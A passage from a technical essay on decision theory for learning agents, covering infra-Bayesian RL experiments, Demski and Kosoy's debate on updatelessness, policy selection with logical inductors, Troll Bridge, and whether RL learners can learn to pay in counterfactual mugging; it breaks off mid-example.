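**Newcomb's problem.** The agent's switch to one-boxing at a predictor accuracy of 0.55 follows from the payoffs. These are 10 or 0 for one-boxing and 11 or 1 for two-boxing, and a predictor with accuracy α fills the opaque box with probability

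F = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

The agent expects 10F from the opaque box, whichever action it draws, and an additional 1 when it two-boxes. The ex ante value is therefore

J = 10F + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + (20α − 11)p.

J rises with p if 20α is greater than 11, so one-boxing is best when α is above 0.55 and two-boxing is best when it is below. At exactly 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. The agent knew both the payoffs and α, and Aryal and colleagues write that there was nothing for it to learn. It also had no Knightian uncertainty. Any program that calculated J for each p and picked the p with the highest J would have done the same.

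In a bandit with unknown probabilities, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step in ways the agent cannot predict. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per round than the better arm would give, while an agent that always pulled arm 1 could average 0.5 less.

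Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Some of these Bayesian agents chose arm 1, but Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that one with a uniform prior would also choose arm 2. The result therefore shows that a Bayesian agent's choice depends on its prior, but not that an agent with a sensible prior would do worse. The infra-Bayesian agent never learns from its rewards in this test, so it would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept giving higher rewards.

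**The trap bandit.** In the final experiment, the agent does learn despite its Knightian uncertainty. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the arm with the 0.7 probability also has a small chance of giving a catastrophic reward of −1,000.

The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky, and ordinary probabilities for which arm pays more. The two Bayesian agents start with a prior probability that the world is risky. One is greedy and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acting as if it were true. Regret is measured relative to an agent that knows everything about its world.

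| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 0% |
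| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent quickly learned which arm gave a reward less often and stayed with that arm. In mostly risky worlds, it avoided the heavy losses of the Bayesian agents that believed the world was almost certainly safe. A greedy Bayesian agent with the correct prior did equally well. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian agent.

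The regrets in the table imply runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of a trapped arm. The arm that gives a reward more often is worth 0.7 per round in a safe world and 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 in a risky one, while the other arm is worth 0.3 in both. Avoiding the first arm loses 0.4 per round if the world is safe and gains 9.6 if it is risky, so avoiding it is better on average if the chance of a risky world is above 4%. A Bayesian whose prior for a risky world was above 4% would also avoid that arm once it knew which one gave a reward more often. The Bayesians that did badly had a prior of 1% when the true chance was 99%.

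### How far the title's claim holds

The trap bandit experiment by Aryal and colleagues supports a narrow version of the claim in their title, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. A designer who can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and cares more about avoiding one than about average reward, has a reason to prefer the infra-Bayesian agent. The experiment doesn't show an advantage over a Bayesian agent with a reasonable prior or over the robust RL methods that already plan for the worst case, because it didn't include either.

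The evidence on updateless behaviour is weaker still. The agent learned only in experiments without a predictor, and in the experiments with one, it already knew how the predictor would respond. The agent also lacks the regret guarantees of the bandit algorithms. Aryal and colleagues say that its regret bounds remain linear, so they allow the same average loss per round however long the agent runs. In the safe trap worlds, the agent loses 0.4 per round for as long as it avoids the better arm.

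## Agents that must also ignore some of their own conclusions

The infra-Bayesian update stops an agent from abandoning a good plan because of something it observes, but an agent that reasons at length can also abandon one because of something it works out. Abram Demski argues that learning from reward can therefore produce only part of UDT. The rest requires logical updatelessness, which means choosing a policy without relying on some of the conclusions the agent has already reached by reasoning.

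### Agent simulates predictor

The usual illustration is a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor". The agent and the predictor have each other's source code, but the agent has far more computing power. The predictor cannot run the agent's program to the end, so it reasons about the program in more general terms and fills the opaque box if it concludes that the agent will one-box. The agent can run the predictor's program to the end, so it can find out what is in the box before choosing.

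An agent that does this is in the same position as one that looks into a transparent box. Two-boxing earns 5 more whatever the agent finds, so it sees no reason to one-box. Even a weak predictor can work out that such an agent always two-boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty and the agent earns 5. A simpler agent that predictably one-boxed would have earned 10.

The formula for UDT 1.1 does not prevent this, because the agent derives the prediction from source code it had from the start rather than observing it. Once the agent has calculated that the box is empty, it compares all its possible mappings on that assumption, and two-boxing scores highest.

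If the agent met the predictor often enough, a search over whole policies could find that one-boxing earns more. But in the exchange with Kosoy under Finnveden's post, Demski was mostly thinking of an agent that has never met this predictor.

### Sure gains and gambles

In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski distinguishes this problem from counterfactual mugging. An agent that could simulate the predictor but one-boxes anyway collects the 10 itself, which Demski calls all-upside updatelessness. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays gets nothing back, and the gain goes to a possible self that it no longer believes in, which he calls mixed-upside updatelessness. Whether paying counts as a gain depends on the probability the agent's prior gave each branch.

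That prior is hard to specify when a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Demski describes a counterfactual mugging that depends on whether a large number is prime, and asks how many rules of thumb about primes the agent should apply before deciding. Suppose the predictor picks a ten-digit number. If the number is composite, the predictor asks for 1. If it is prime, the predictor pays 10 if the agent would have paid for a composite number. A policy of paying is worthwhile if the probability that the number is prime exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

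- If the agent considers only the number's length, the probability is about 4.5%, so it should refuse.
- If it has also checked that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide the number, the probability is about 17%, so it should pay.
- If it then finds that 7 divides the number, the probability is zero, so it should refuse.

Each answer is right given how much arithmetic the agent has done, and UDT gives no reason to prefer one amount to another. Demski therefore suspects that the two types of case need different mechanisms. He thinks an agent could handle all-upside cases with fairly objective guarantees, but mixed-upside cases would require messier compromises.

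### Choosing a policy after a little thought

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes a method that covers both types to some extent. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or disprove them. The algorithm works like a market in which a statement's price is its probability. It sets prices so that no trader from a large class of programs can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses. For example, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a distant digit of π being 7 when it cannot yet calculate that digit.

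On day n, the agent has time to run the inductor for n steps. It uses them as follows.

1. It runs the inductor for only f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n.
2. It uses the probabilities it has at that point to choose a policy. Here a policy is a program that takes the inductor's later state as input and returns an action.
3. It runs the inductor for the full n steps.
4. It gives the result to the policy it chose in step 2 and takes the action that the policy returns.

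With m = f(n), step 2 picks the policy p that maximises

E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and the policy on day x is p],

where U(x) is the utility on day x and E_m is the expectation after m steps. The formula refers to an unspecified day x because n may be too large for the inductor to have priced any statements about it so early. If f(n) is log₂ n rounded down, for example, the agent thinks for 19 steps before it chooses a policy for day 1,000,000. At that stage x could be any day from 524,288 to 1,048,575.

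The agent also follows a randomly chosen policy now and then, so that its estimates for every policy become accurate. It must add new candidate policies slowly, because if it added many poorly understood ones at once, the one with the highest estimate would often be one it had overrated. When candidates are added slowly, a trader can profit by betting against the top ones whenever they are overrated, which corrects the estimates.

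To see how this solves "agent simulates predictor", suppose the predictor can run the inductor for √n steps, which is 1,000 steps on day 1,000,000. It can repeat the 19 steps in which the agent chose its policy, so it knows which policy the agent will follow. The agent calculates the prediction only later, when its policy is already fixed. If the predictor fills the box with a probability that matches the agent's probability of one-boxing, the best policy is always to one-box, which earns 10. If it fills the box whenever the agent's probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the best policy one-boxes just often enough to meet that threshold and earns about 10.25.

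An agent using the same method pays in counterfactual mugging with a mathematical coin if f(n) steps are too few to work out how the coin landed. It refuses to pay in XOR blackmail, since paying does not change the probability of termites.

### How long to think first

If f grows slowly, the agent is ignorant of more facts when it chooses its policy, so it can be updateless about more of them, but it also knows less about what its policies would do. With f(n) = log₂ n, the agent does not get 1,000 steps to choose its policy until day 2^1000. With f(n) = ∛n, it gets 1,000 steps by day one billion, but it can no longer be updateless about facts that take fewer than 1,000 steps to work out.

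Suppose, as an extreme example, that a creator wants an agent to plant flowers and runs its program only after checking that it will. Planting flowers is bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. If the agent knows that it exists when it chooses a policy, it has no reason to plant any. So f(n) has to be small enough that the agent has not yet worked out that it exists.

Demski calls the method "a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight" because it gives no guidance on choosing f. The choice matters because an f that grows too slowly makes the agent worse off. Demski told Kosoy that such a parameter would matter less if a more extreme value were always better.

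In a later comment under the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested letting the agent also choose its method of policy selection. It would think for f(f(n)) steps, decide how to use what it knows after f(n) steps to pick a policy, and then continue as before. Demski replied that he would rather respect human intuitions about which facts to ignore, because an agent that ignores too much might give up control to beings that don't exist, while one that ignores too little might miss chances to cooperate.

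Martín Soto, who has worked on the problem with Demski, thought extra levels would protect the agent from more facts but also give more power to its most ignorant stage. He argued that no general solution exists, because an agent can know which facts are better ignored only by thinking about them or by starting with a lucky prior. That seems right for mixed-upside cases, where the prime-number example already gives three answers. It is less clearly right for "agent simulates predictor", where the agent may see that one-boxing is the better policy without knowing the prediction.

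A participant in the discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* raised a further difficulty, using a model in which working out a mathematical coin takes a long proof, the predictor searches medium proofs, and the agent searches only short ones. The agent pays, as UDT recommends, but only because it cannot work out what would happen if it refused. To work that out, it would have to know that no medium proof settles the coin, but an agent too weak to work out the coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard. Demski replied that a logical inductor could learn from experience, without a proof, that coins of this kind are hard. The participant accepted that this might work.

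### A bridge that slower thinking does not help the agent cross

Policy selection fails in a problem called Troll Bridge, whatever f is. An agent earns 5 for staying where it is and 10 for crossing a bridge safely. A troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent is exploring, so crossing then earns 0. Demski sketches a proof, based mainly on a colleague's ideas, that the agent eventually refuses to cross.

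1. Suppose the agent can prove within f(n) steps that crossing earns 0.
2. It will then choose a policy that stays put, so it will cross only when it is exploring.
3. The troll blows up the bridge when the agent is exploring, so crossing does earn 0.
4. The agent can follow steps 1 to 3, so it can prove that if the statement "crossing earns 0" is provable, then it is true.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. The agent therefore proves that crossing earns 0.

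With a slow f, the agent still finds this proof, but later. Experience doesn't correct the mistake either, because the agent now crosses only when exploring, and each of those crossings ends in an explosion.

Demski had not checked the sketch in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial money favoured crossing. Demski answered that this trader would lose all its money immediately if the price of a statement jumps to 1 as soon as the inductor proves it. He agreed that the argument needed a more thorough check.

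### Learning when to decide

Demski's other method, practice on smaller problems, has no fixed f, because the agent learns for itself when an early decision pays.

This relies on treating a decision as something the agent can make partway through its deliberation. If the agent spends all its time calculating probabilities and decides only at the end, a slower predictor cannot foresee that it will one-box. But the predictor can follow the beginning of the deliberation. If the agent settles on one-boxing during that part, it can keep refining its probabilities afterwards, and the predictor can still foresee its decision.

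But the practice takes time. Suppose the predictor can follow the agent's first 1,000 steps and each practice problem takes 20 steps. The agent can then work through at most 50 problems before a decision to one-box comes too late for the predictor to see. This is much the same trade-off as the choice of f, except that the agent learns where to stop instead of relying on its designer. A designer could ease the trade-off by having the agent practise long before it meets a predictor, so that the program the predictor inspects has already learned to decide early.

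### UDT1.01

Diffractor's *UDT1.01*, a series begun in 2024, tries to replace the single cutoff f(n) with a rule about which earlier self to trust. It treats the agent's conclusions about how its actions affect the world as observations that the agent could not have planned for. An agent cannot prepare a response to every such conclusion in advance, because choosing sensible responses would require further conclusions of the same kind.

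An agent usually does better if it thinks more before choosing. Suppose one of two actions earns 10 and the other earns 0, and the agent does not yet know which is which. It expects to earn 5 if it chooses now, but it earns 10 if it works out the answer first. More generally, the expected value of choosing the best action after more thought is at least as high as the value of the action that looks best now.

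This argument assumes that committing to an action now is worth no more than taking the same action later. The assumption fails when a weak predictor can see present commitments but cannot foresee later choices. In "agent simulates predictor", one-boxing is worth 10 if the agent commits to it early, but nothing if the agent decides later, because the predictor then leaves the box empty.

*UDT1.01* handles this by judging each effect of an action from a different point in the agent's past.

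- For ordinary effects on the future, the agent uses its current beliefs.
- For effects on its own past, which arise when a predictor foresaw the action, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self that expected those effects.
- For effects on other branches, as in counterfactual mugging, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that did not yet know which branch it would be in.
- A correction is added for cases in which an early commitment has an influence that the later self would not take into account.

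The agent adds these effects together, so no early plan is absolute. For example, it would keep a promise that was meant to hold even when a life is at stake, but might break the promise if the fate of the world turned out to depend on breaking it.

The series also reduces how much the agent has to learn. Describing how the choice in every situation affects every other situation takes about |A| · |O|²ⁿ numbers, where |A| is the number of actions, |O| the number of possible observations and n the number of steps. If the agent tracks only how each future choice affects its current expected utility, it needs about |A| · |O|ⁿ. With two actions, two possible observations and ten steps, that is about 2,000 numbers instead of 2 million. The agent could also learn from experience that a type of action, such as keeping secrets, tends to help it, without tracing exactly how.

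Even the smaller number grows exponentially with n. Grouping similar situations would reduce it much further, but Diffractor has no principled way to group them. Diffractor also tried to supply the necessary beliefs with a logical inductor and did not quite succeed. The series was planned to present an algorithm in the eighth of ten posts, but its index lists only the first five.

### Whether the agent would keep its method

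An agent that could rewrite itself might discard any of these methods. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests that a chosen policy would often have no reason to replace itself with another of similar speed, since it could work out what the other policy would do and do the same. But this is because the agent has locked in its choice, and the post doesn't show how an agent could keep reconsidering its policy and still endorse its earlier choice.

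In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time, and consider several versions of UDT. Earlier research on agents that must prove their actions acceptable ran into serious obstacles from Löb's theorem, but agents that reason with probabilities can avoid these obstacles.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* describes an earlier theorem as showing that a UDT 1.0 agent has no strict preference for modifying itself. The theorem assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent is never ignorant of the prediction, so the theorem doesn't cover the problem that policy selection addresses. The newer work claims to replace omniscience with a condition on the agent's logical inductor. One of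 the original assumptions can then be wrong, but the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. If the proof is correct, it shows that the agent is content with its decision procedure, but not how long it should think before choosing a policy.

### What Demski and Kosoy still disagree about

Kosoy's main reply to Demski is that an ordinary learner can discover the value of being predictable, as her agent does when it learns to avoid programs that need too much computation for the predictor to simulate. In the exchange under Finnveden's post, she also considers what happens if the agent learns exactly how the predictor's output depends on its own internal state. That knowledge leads the agent to two-box in "agent simulates predictor". But as a hypothesis it guarantees only 5, because it does not specify what state the agent will be in. The hypothesis about avoiding computationally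 demanding programs guarantees 10, so the learner ends up acting on it.

This lets a learner become predictable without ignoring anything it knows, but it depends on many rounds and on a prior in which running a program can affect the outside world. Kosoy thinks such a prior is more realistic anyway, though he notes that it has a drawback.

Demski objected that Kosoy's impatient two-boxer has the same fault as a hyperbolic discounter, whose preference between two future rewards can reverse as they get closer. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 per step and the agent meets the predictor every 100 steps. The discounted totals depend on how the predictor works.

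| Predictor | Always one-box | Always two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the agent's last choice, with a full box at the first meeting | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| Is right from the first meeting | 15.8 | 7.9 |

Kosoy is right about the first predictor, and Demski agreed that a steeply discounting agent should two-box if the initial prediction is random or fixed. With the second predictor, one-boxing earns more however steeply the agent discounts. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent could face a weak predictor that is right the first time, and could know that it was facing one, rather than about discounting.

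Kosoy doubted that the combination made sense, since an agent with much more computing power could calculate the prediction and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could do this but has no particular reason to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. His answer is persuasive if the predictor leaves the box empty whenever it cannot tell what the agent will do, because an agent that did the opposite of that prediction would take only the empty box and earn nothing.

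Kosoy's question about how the agent could know is harder to answer. Demski proposes that the agent learns this by thinking about smaller problems, but he gives no proof or experiment showing that the lesson would carry over to a predictor the agent has never encountered.

Demski softened his position on whether very weak predictors pose a fair problem. He was willing to stop requiring a theory to solve the purely logical versions, as long as it solved the versions in which an agent can learn about the predictor. He still thought it notable that the same problems arise in both settings. Vladimir Nesov, who leaned towards Kosoy's view, suggested that a predictor makes a kind of commitment when it gives up on an agent it cannot simulate. An agent that could outthink the predictor would then still have to make itself easy to predict to get a full box.

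The mixed-upside cases remain in dispute. Kosoy doubts that every sophisticated agent must solve counterfactual mugging. Demski thinks the argument for paying is strong when the agent has a meaningful prior over what it might observe. He accepts that the argument is weaker when the uncertainty is about mathematics, but doesn't think this justifies giving up updateless principles altogether.

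## Whether an agent can learn what happens in a branch it never visits

Kosoy has doubts about counterfactual mugging partly because an agent may be unable to learn how the predictor behaves. The agent hands over money only after tails, and the predictor rewards it only after heads. The cost and the benefit of paying therefore never occur in the same episode, so the agent cannot learn from any single episode that paying is worthwhile.

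### What each learner measures

Vladimir Nesov chose the usual sums in *Counterfactual Mugging*, the post that introduced the problem. The predictor asks for $100 after tails and offers $10,000 after heads. Let q be the probability that the agent agrees to the request, and suppose the predictor pays out after heads with the same probability. The ex ante value is then

J = ½ · 10,000q − ½ · 100q = 4,950q,

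so the updateless policy always pays. Whether a learner moves towards that policy depends on what it measures.

| Learner | What it measures | Signal about paying |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based | Paying against refusing after tails | −100 against 0 |
| REINFORCE | Recorded answers, weighted by return | −50 |
| Black-box search | Average return of whole policies | +4,950 |
| REINFORCE with the simulated answer recorded | Answers on both sides of the coin | +5,000 − 50 |

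REINFORCE goes wrong here for the same reason as in Newcomb's problem. The coin lands tails in half of all episodes, and paying then loses 100, so the gradient is −50 at every q. When the coin lands heads, the agent may receive 10,000, but it takes no action, so REINFORCE has no action to make more likely. If the predictor runs a copy of the agent and the learner records the copy's answer as a step, the heads episodes add the missing +5,000 to the gradient.

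A learner that knows the predictor's rule could reconstruct this record from its rewards. After heads, a payment of 10,000 means the copy agreed to pay, and no payment means it refused. But if the learner is mistaken about the rule, its gradient can be badly wrong. Suppose the predictor pays everybody after heads. At q = ½, the learner would credit those payments to an imaginary decision to pay. This would add 10,000 to its gradient, although the true slope of J is −50.

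Black-box search doesn't need this knowledge. To compare q = 0.4 with q = 0.6, it needs about 150 episodes at each setting for the difference in average return to reach twice its standard error.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) claims that a policy-gradient method would learn a form of updateless behaviour if it credited each choice with the reward from the entire episode, including reward that came before the choice. This doesn't help in counterfactual mugging, because an episode in which the coin lands tails contains no reward except the loss of 100, so the gradient is still −50.

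The claim holds in a narrower case. Suppose there is no coin, and the predictor pays the agent 10,000 at the start of an episode if it expects the agent to hand over 100 at the end. If the predictor knows the agent's random seed, it makes the early payment in exactly the episodes in which the agent hands over the 100. A method that credits the action with the whole episode's reward then compares 9,900 for paying with 0 for refusing, while one that counts only later rewards compares −100 with 0. If the predictor instead samples its own action from the policy, the early payment is equally likely whichever action the agent takes, and both methods move towards refusing.

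No published experiment seems to train agents on counterfactual mugging itself. The closest is probably Alexander and colleagues' test with Tempting Button. Leaving the button alone corresponds to paying the mugger, since the agent gives up reward where it makes the choice and earns more reward elsewhere. All four standard agents mostly pushed the button, as we would expect from the first two rows of the table.

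### The same problem in a card game

The predictor can be another player in a game. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p².

Suppose the two cards are equally likely and Bob knows how often Alice shows each one. If she never shows a card, Bob always says ½ and she loses 0.25 every time. She could show a low card and lose nothing. But if she always does that, Bob can infer that any hidden card is high, so she loses 1 whenever she draws a high card and 0.5 on average. Keeping low cards hidden is the better policy, even though she then loses 0.25 on each low card instead of nothing.

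A learner that starts by hiding every card would get this wrong. REINFORCE estimates that showing low cards more often gains 0.125 per unit of probability, when it actually loses 0.125. Alice does see evidence against showing low cards, because her losses after high cards rise from 0.25 towards 1 as she shows more low ones. But to notice the connection, she has to compare rounds in which she followed different policies.

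### Rules that the agent cannot tell apart

The same is true of the mugging. Here are four rules that a predictor might follow after heads. A commenter under Nesov's post proposed the last rule and called the predictor that follows it "No-mega".

| After heads, the predictor pays | An agent that always refuses receives | An agent that always pays receives | Slope of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that would have paid | 0 | 10,000 | +4,950 |
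| Nobody | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| Everybody | 10,000 | 10,000 | −50 |
| Agents that would have refused | 10,000 | 0 | −5,050 |

An agent that always refuses gets nothing after heads under either of the first two rules, so it can't tell them apart however long it plays. If the first rule is true, it misses out on 4,950 per episode. An agent that always pays can't distinguish the first rule from the third, and if the third is true, it wastes 50 per episode. With these sums, an agent stuck on refusing could lose 99 times as much as one stuck on paying.

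As in Newcomb's problem, randomising at a fixed rate doesn't help. Let g(q) be the probability of a payment after heads when the agent's policy is q, so that J = 5,000 · g(q) − 50q. An agent that keeps q at ½ learns only g(½), but the best policy depends on how g changes with q.

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that shares the agent's random seed removes this difficulty, because the contents of the box then match the action in every episode. In counterfactual mugging, the agent takes no action after heads, so its ordinary record contains no action to compare with the payment. It could instead draw its answer before the coin lands and write it down. If the predictor sees that draw, the agent will find that payments after heads arrive exactly when it had written "pay", and it can learn the rule without ever changing q. If the predictor makes an independent draw, the notes don't help, because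 at a fixed q the payments are unrelated to what the agent wrote.

### When exploration helps

Exploration reveals the predictor's rule only if it changes the policy that the predictor reads. An ε-greedy learner that prefers to refuse and keeps ε at 0.01 pays 1% of the time, so the predictor reads q = 0.01 in every episode and pays out after 1% of heads. The learner tries both actions infinitely often, as the convergence theorems require, but it never gets evidence about any other value of q.

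Lowering ε during training varies the policy. If ε falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the average payment after heads falls from 5,000 to 100. But an ordinary value-based learner cannot connect that decline with its behaviour after tails. Even a learner that looked for a connection might attribute the decline to the passage of time.

Choosing a policy at random for each episode avoids this. A learner could follow "always pay" in some episodes and "always refuse" in others, then compare what it receives after heads. If the first rule is true, one payment of 10,000 after heads under "always pay" and one heads result with no payment under "always refuse" would be strong evidence for it. But this works only if the predictor sees which policy the learner has drawn. If it sees only the program that picks between the two with equal probability, it reads q = ½ in every episode, and the learner again has no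 variation to learn from.

A different kind of exploration helps when an agent never reaches a branch, as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In an interview on AXRP, Kosoy described adding a biased coin that occasionally reverses the agent's intended action. The predictor forecasts the intention before the coin lands, then fills the box according to the action that the forecast and the coin together imply. If it wrongly expects the agent to two-box, an occasional reversal makes it fill the box anyway, so the agent sees a full box and can prove the forecast wrong. Kosoy finds the method "a little hacky", though she notes that learning algorithms often need some noise.

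Counterfactual mugging doesn't need this noise, because the agent already meets heads and tails equally often. What it lacks is evidence that connects them.

### Committing before the coin lands

In the 2019 discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy argued that RL with incomplete models fails at counterfactual mugging. The agent's models link its actions to what it later observes, so none of them can represent a predictor that responds to what the agent would have done in another world. She added that it was unclear how any agent could learn from observation that a predictor does this.

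Her solution was to let the agent precommit. Suppose that before each toss the agent can bind itself to pay, and the predictor sees whether it has. Binding itself is then worth 4,950 on average, and declining is worth nothing. The agent can try both actions and observe their payoffs, so even Q-learning would discover the difference.

This changes the problem Nesov posed. He considered a contract under which the agent would owe a third party $1,000 if it refused to pay the predictor, which would make paying cheaper than refusing after tails. He ruled out such contracts by stipulating that the agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed.

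Kosoy's claim seems right for the models she had in mind but too strong for learners in general. A black-box search can find that paying is better without representing the other world. But it does this by fixing a policy before the coin lands and keeping it for the whole episode, which is effectively a short commitment. The search also meets the condition in the previous section, because it varies the policy that the predictor reads.

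Demski objected that an agent able to commit might do so before it knew enough about the world to commit wisely, and harm itself permanently. *Embedded Agency* raises a related difficulty for UDT. An agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self can't know enough to make all its decisions.

Kosoy answered that commitments have to expire after a finite time. If the predictor turned out to reward nobody, a commitment to pay for ten episodes would cost 500 on average, while a permanent one would cost 50 per episode forever. She acknowledged that the agent could still ruin itself in an environment with traps, but considered that a separate problem.

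Demski agreed that this would generally work, except in games where each agent tries to commit before the others. He still hoped to avoid an arbitrary time limit. Kosoy suggested that the agent might choose any finite limit as it went along, and Demski listed some ways to do so:

- The agent names a time limit when it commits.
- It names a time by which it will have named the limit.
- It names an ordinal, a kind of number that extends counting beyond the finite, and must name a smaller one at every step. Any such sequence eventually ends, though the agent need not know in advance when.

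He thought the best test of a scheme was whether it helped a learner achieve a good regret bound. An expiry date limits both the damage from a bad commitment and the benefit of a good one. The commitment has to last from the prediction until the request, so a ten-episode limit is useless against a predictor that decides 100 episodes ahead.

### Whether infra-Bayesianism changed Kosoy's answer

By the 2021 AXRP interview, Kosoy had come to think that the agent's models could include the rule. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can express it using only actions and observations. The hypothesis sends the agent to Nirvana, where the reward is infinite, if the agent's answer after tails contradicts the prediction.

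| | Predictor expects payment | Predictor expects refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 4,950 | Nirvana after tails | 4,950 |
| Agent refuses | Nirvana after tails | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises its worst case therefore pays, without a separate way to commit.

Kosoy also claimed that an agent will converge to the updateless payoff if it meets a problem of this kind repeatedly and its prior contains the relevant hypothesis. She gave no proof in the interview. The condition on the prior is also a strong one, since in 2019 she objected to assuming that an agent already had such knowledge.

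This requirement is easier to meet if the agent expects many episodes. Suppose the prior gives probability z to the hypothesis in the table and the rest to a predictor that pays nobody. For a single episode, the expected value of paying is 4,950z − 50(1 − z), which is positive if z exceeds 1%. With more episodes, the agent can pay until the coin first lands heads, then continue paying only if it receives the 10,000. It makes one payment of 100 on average before the first heads. If 100 more episodes follow, the experiment is worthwhile for any z above about 0.02%.

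The verdict changed on whether an agent can represent the rule and whether it needs a special power to commit, but the problem of identifying the rule remains. An infra-Bayesian agent whose prior makes it refuse from the start gets no more evidence about what happens to agents that pay than any other agent that refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent that learns this does so because its prior makes paying look worth trying.

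### Repeated muggings and single ones

Even a learner with no hypothesis about counterfactuals has a reason to pay if the predictor bases its prediction on the learner's past behavior. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an agent that faces the problem repeatedly should pay to improve its chance of getting $10,000 in the next round, and notes that CDT seems to agree. Suppose the predictor assumes that the agent would repeat its last answer. Paying now costs $100 and brings in $10,000 for every heads before the next tails. With a discount factor of γ per round, the expected winnings are worth 10,000γ/(2 − γ) dollars, which exceeds $100 whenever γ is above about 0.02, so almost any agent that keeps track of its last answer should learn to pay.

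Repeating the problem helps an agent learn about the unvisited branch only if the coin is tossed again. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) starts from an iterated counterfactual mugging in which every round concerns the same toss. If that toss landed tails, the agent can pay a hundred times and still have no evidence about what the predictor does after heads.

Nesov's original problem is even harder because he specifies that the deal is unique and that the agent will never see the predictor again. The agent has only the predictor's word and its own prior beliefs to go on. When a commenter posed as the predictor and asked every reader for $100, another replied that readers would first need sufficient reason to believe the message. An agent might find such a reason by checking the predictor's other statements, but this would only be evidence that the predictor is generally honest.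 The agent still would not have observed what happens after heads.

The only reason to pay then comes from the prior, and reasonable priors may favor different policies. Suppose the agent's prior is that it will meet either Nesov's predictor or No-mega, which makes no request and pays $10,000 to agents that would have refused. If No-mega has probability p, paying has an expected value of $4,950(1 − p) and refusing has an expected value of $10,000p, so paying is better if p is below about 33%. An agent that considers the two equally likely should refuse, because No-mega always pays agents that would have refused, while Nesov's predictor pays only after heads.

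Some commenters replied that once the predictor is standing in front of the agent, its existence is certain, while No-mega's is still very unlikely. Another pointed out that an updateless agent isn't supposed to update on who has turned up. Another reply was that even beforehand, an encounter with Nesov's predictor was much more likely than one in which No-mega was also watching. That may well be true, but it is a judgement about the prior, and the agent's own experience can't settle it. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises a similar question about where the coin's probability of one half comes from. With these sums, the exact figure hardly matters, because an agent sure of the predictor's rule should pay if its prior gave heads a probability above about 1%.

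One commenter offered a more everyday version. A neighbour buys a $100 lottery ticket for someone who is out, when only two tickets remain and one of them wins $10,000. The ticket loses, and the neighbour asks for the money back. Several people agreed they would pay, but others noted that the neighbour is a friend who might do the same again, which is an ordinary reason to pay. The comparison also works only if the neighbour would have withheld the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid the $100.

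Even if each agent faces the mugging only once, a designer can run thousands of agents through one coin toss each and keep the policies with the highest average return. This selection will favour paying. An agent trained this way would pay the first predictor it met, even though it had never received anything for doing so.

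## Whether training produces an updateless reasoner or only an updateless policy

If a designer selects agents for their average return in counterfactual mugging, the selected agents will pay, but possibly for different reasons. One may compare policies by their ex ante value. Another may have learned to pay whenever a predictor asks for money. A third may follow some other decision theory that happens to recommend paying in the training problems. The designer would see the difference only when the agents faced a problem that was not in training.

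### What the return leaves open

An agent's policy is the only thing about it that affects its return. Suppose two agents have the same action probabilities after every observation that occurs in training, and after every observation for which a predictor in training predicts their actions. The predictors then treat the two agents alike, and the agents' returns have the same distribution. A method that scores agents only by return can't distinguish between them, however many episodes it runs. Which kind of agent training produces therefore depends on other things, such as the network's starting weights and how easily the training method can reach each kind.

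For example, suppose a designer trains agents on the ordinary Newcomb's problem, with the original sums of $1,000 and $1,000,000 and a predictor that is right 99% of the time whatever the agent does. Three of the agents always one-box and earn $990,000 on average. The first does so from habit, the second follows EDT, and the third is updateless. The three behave differently on two other problems.

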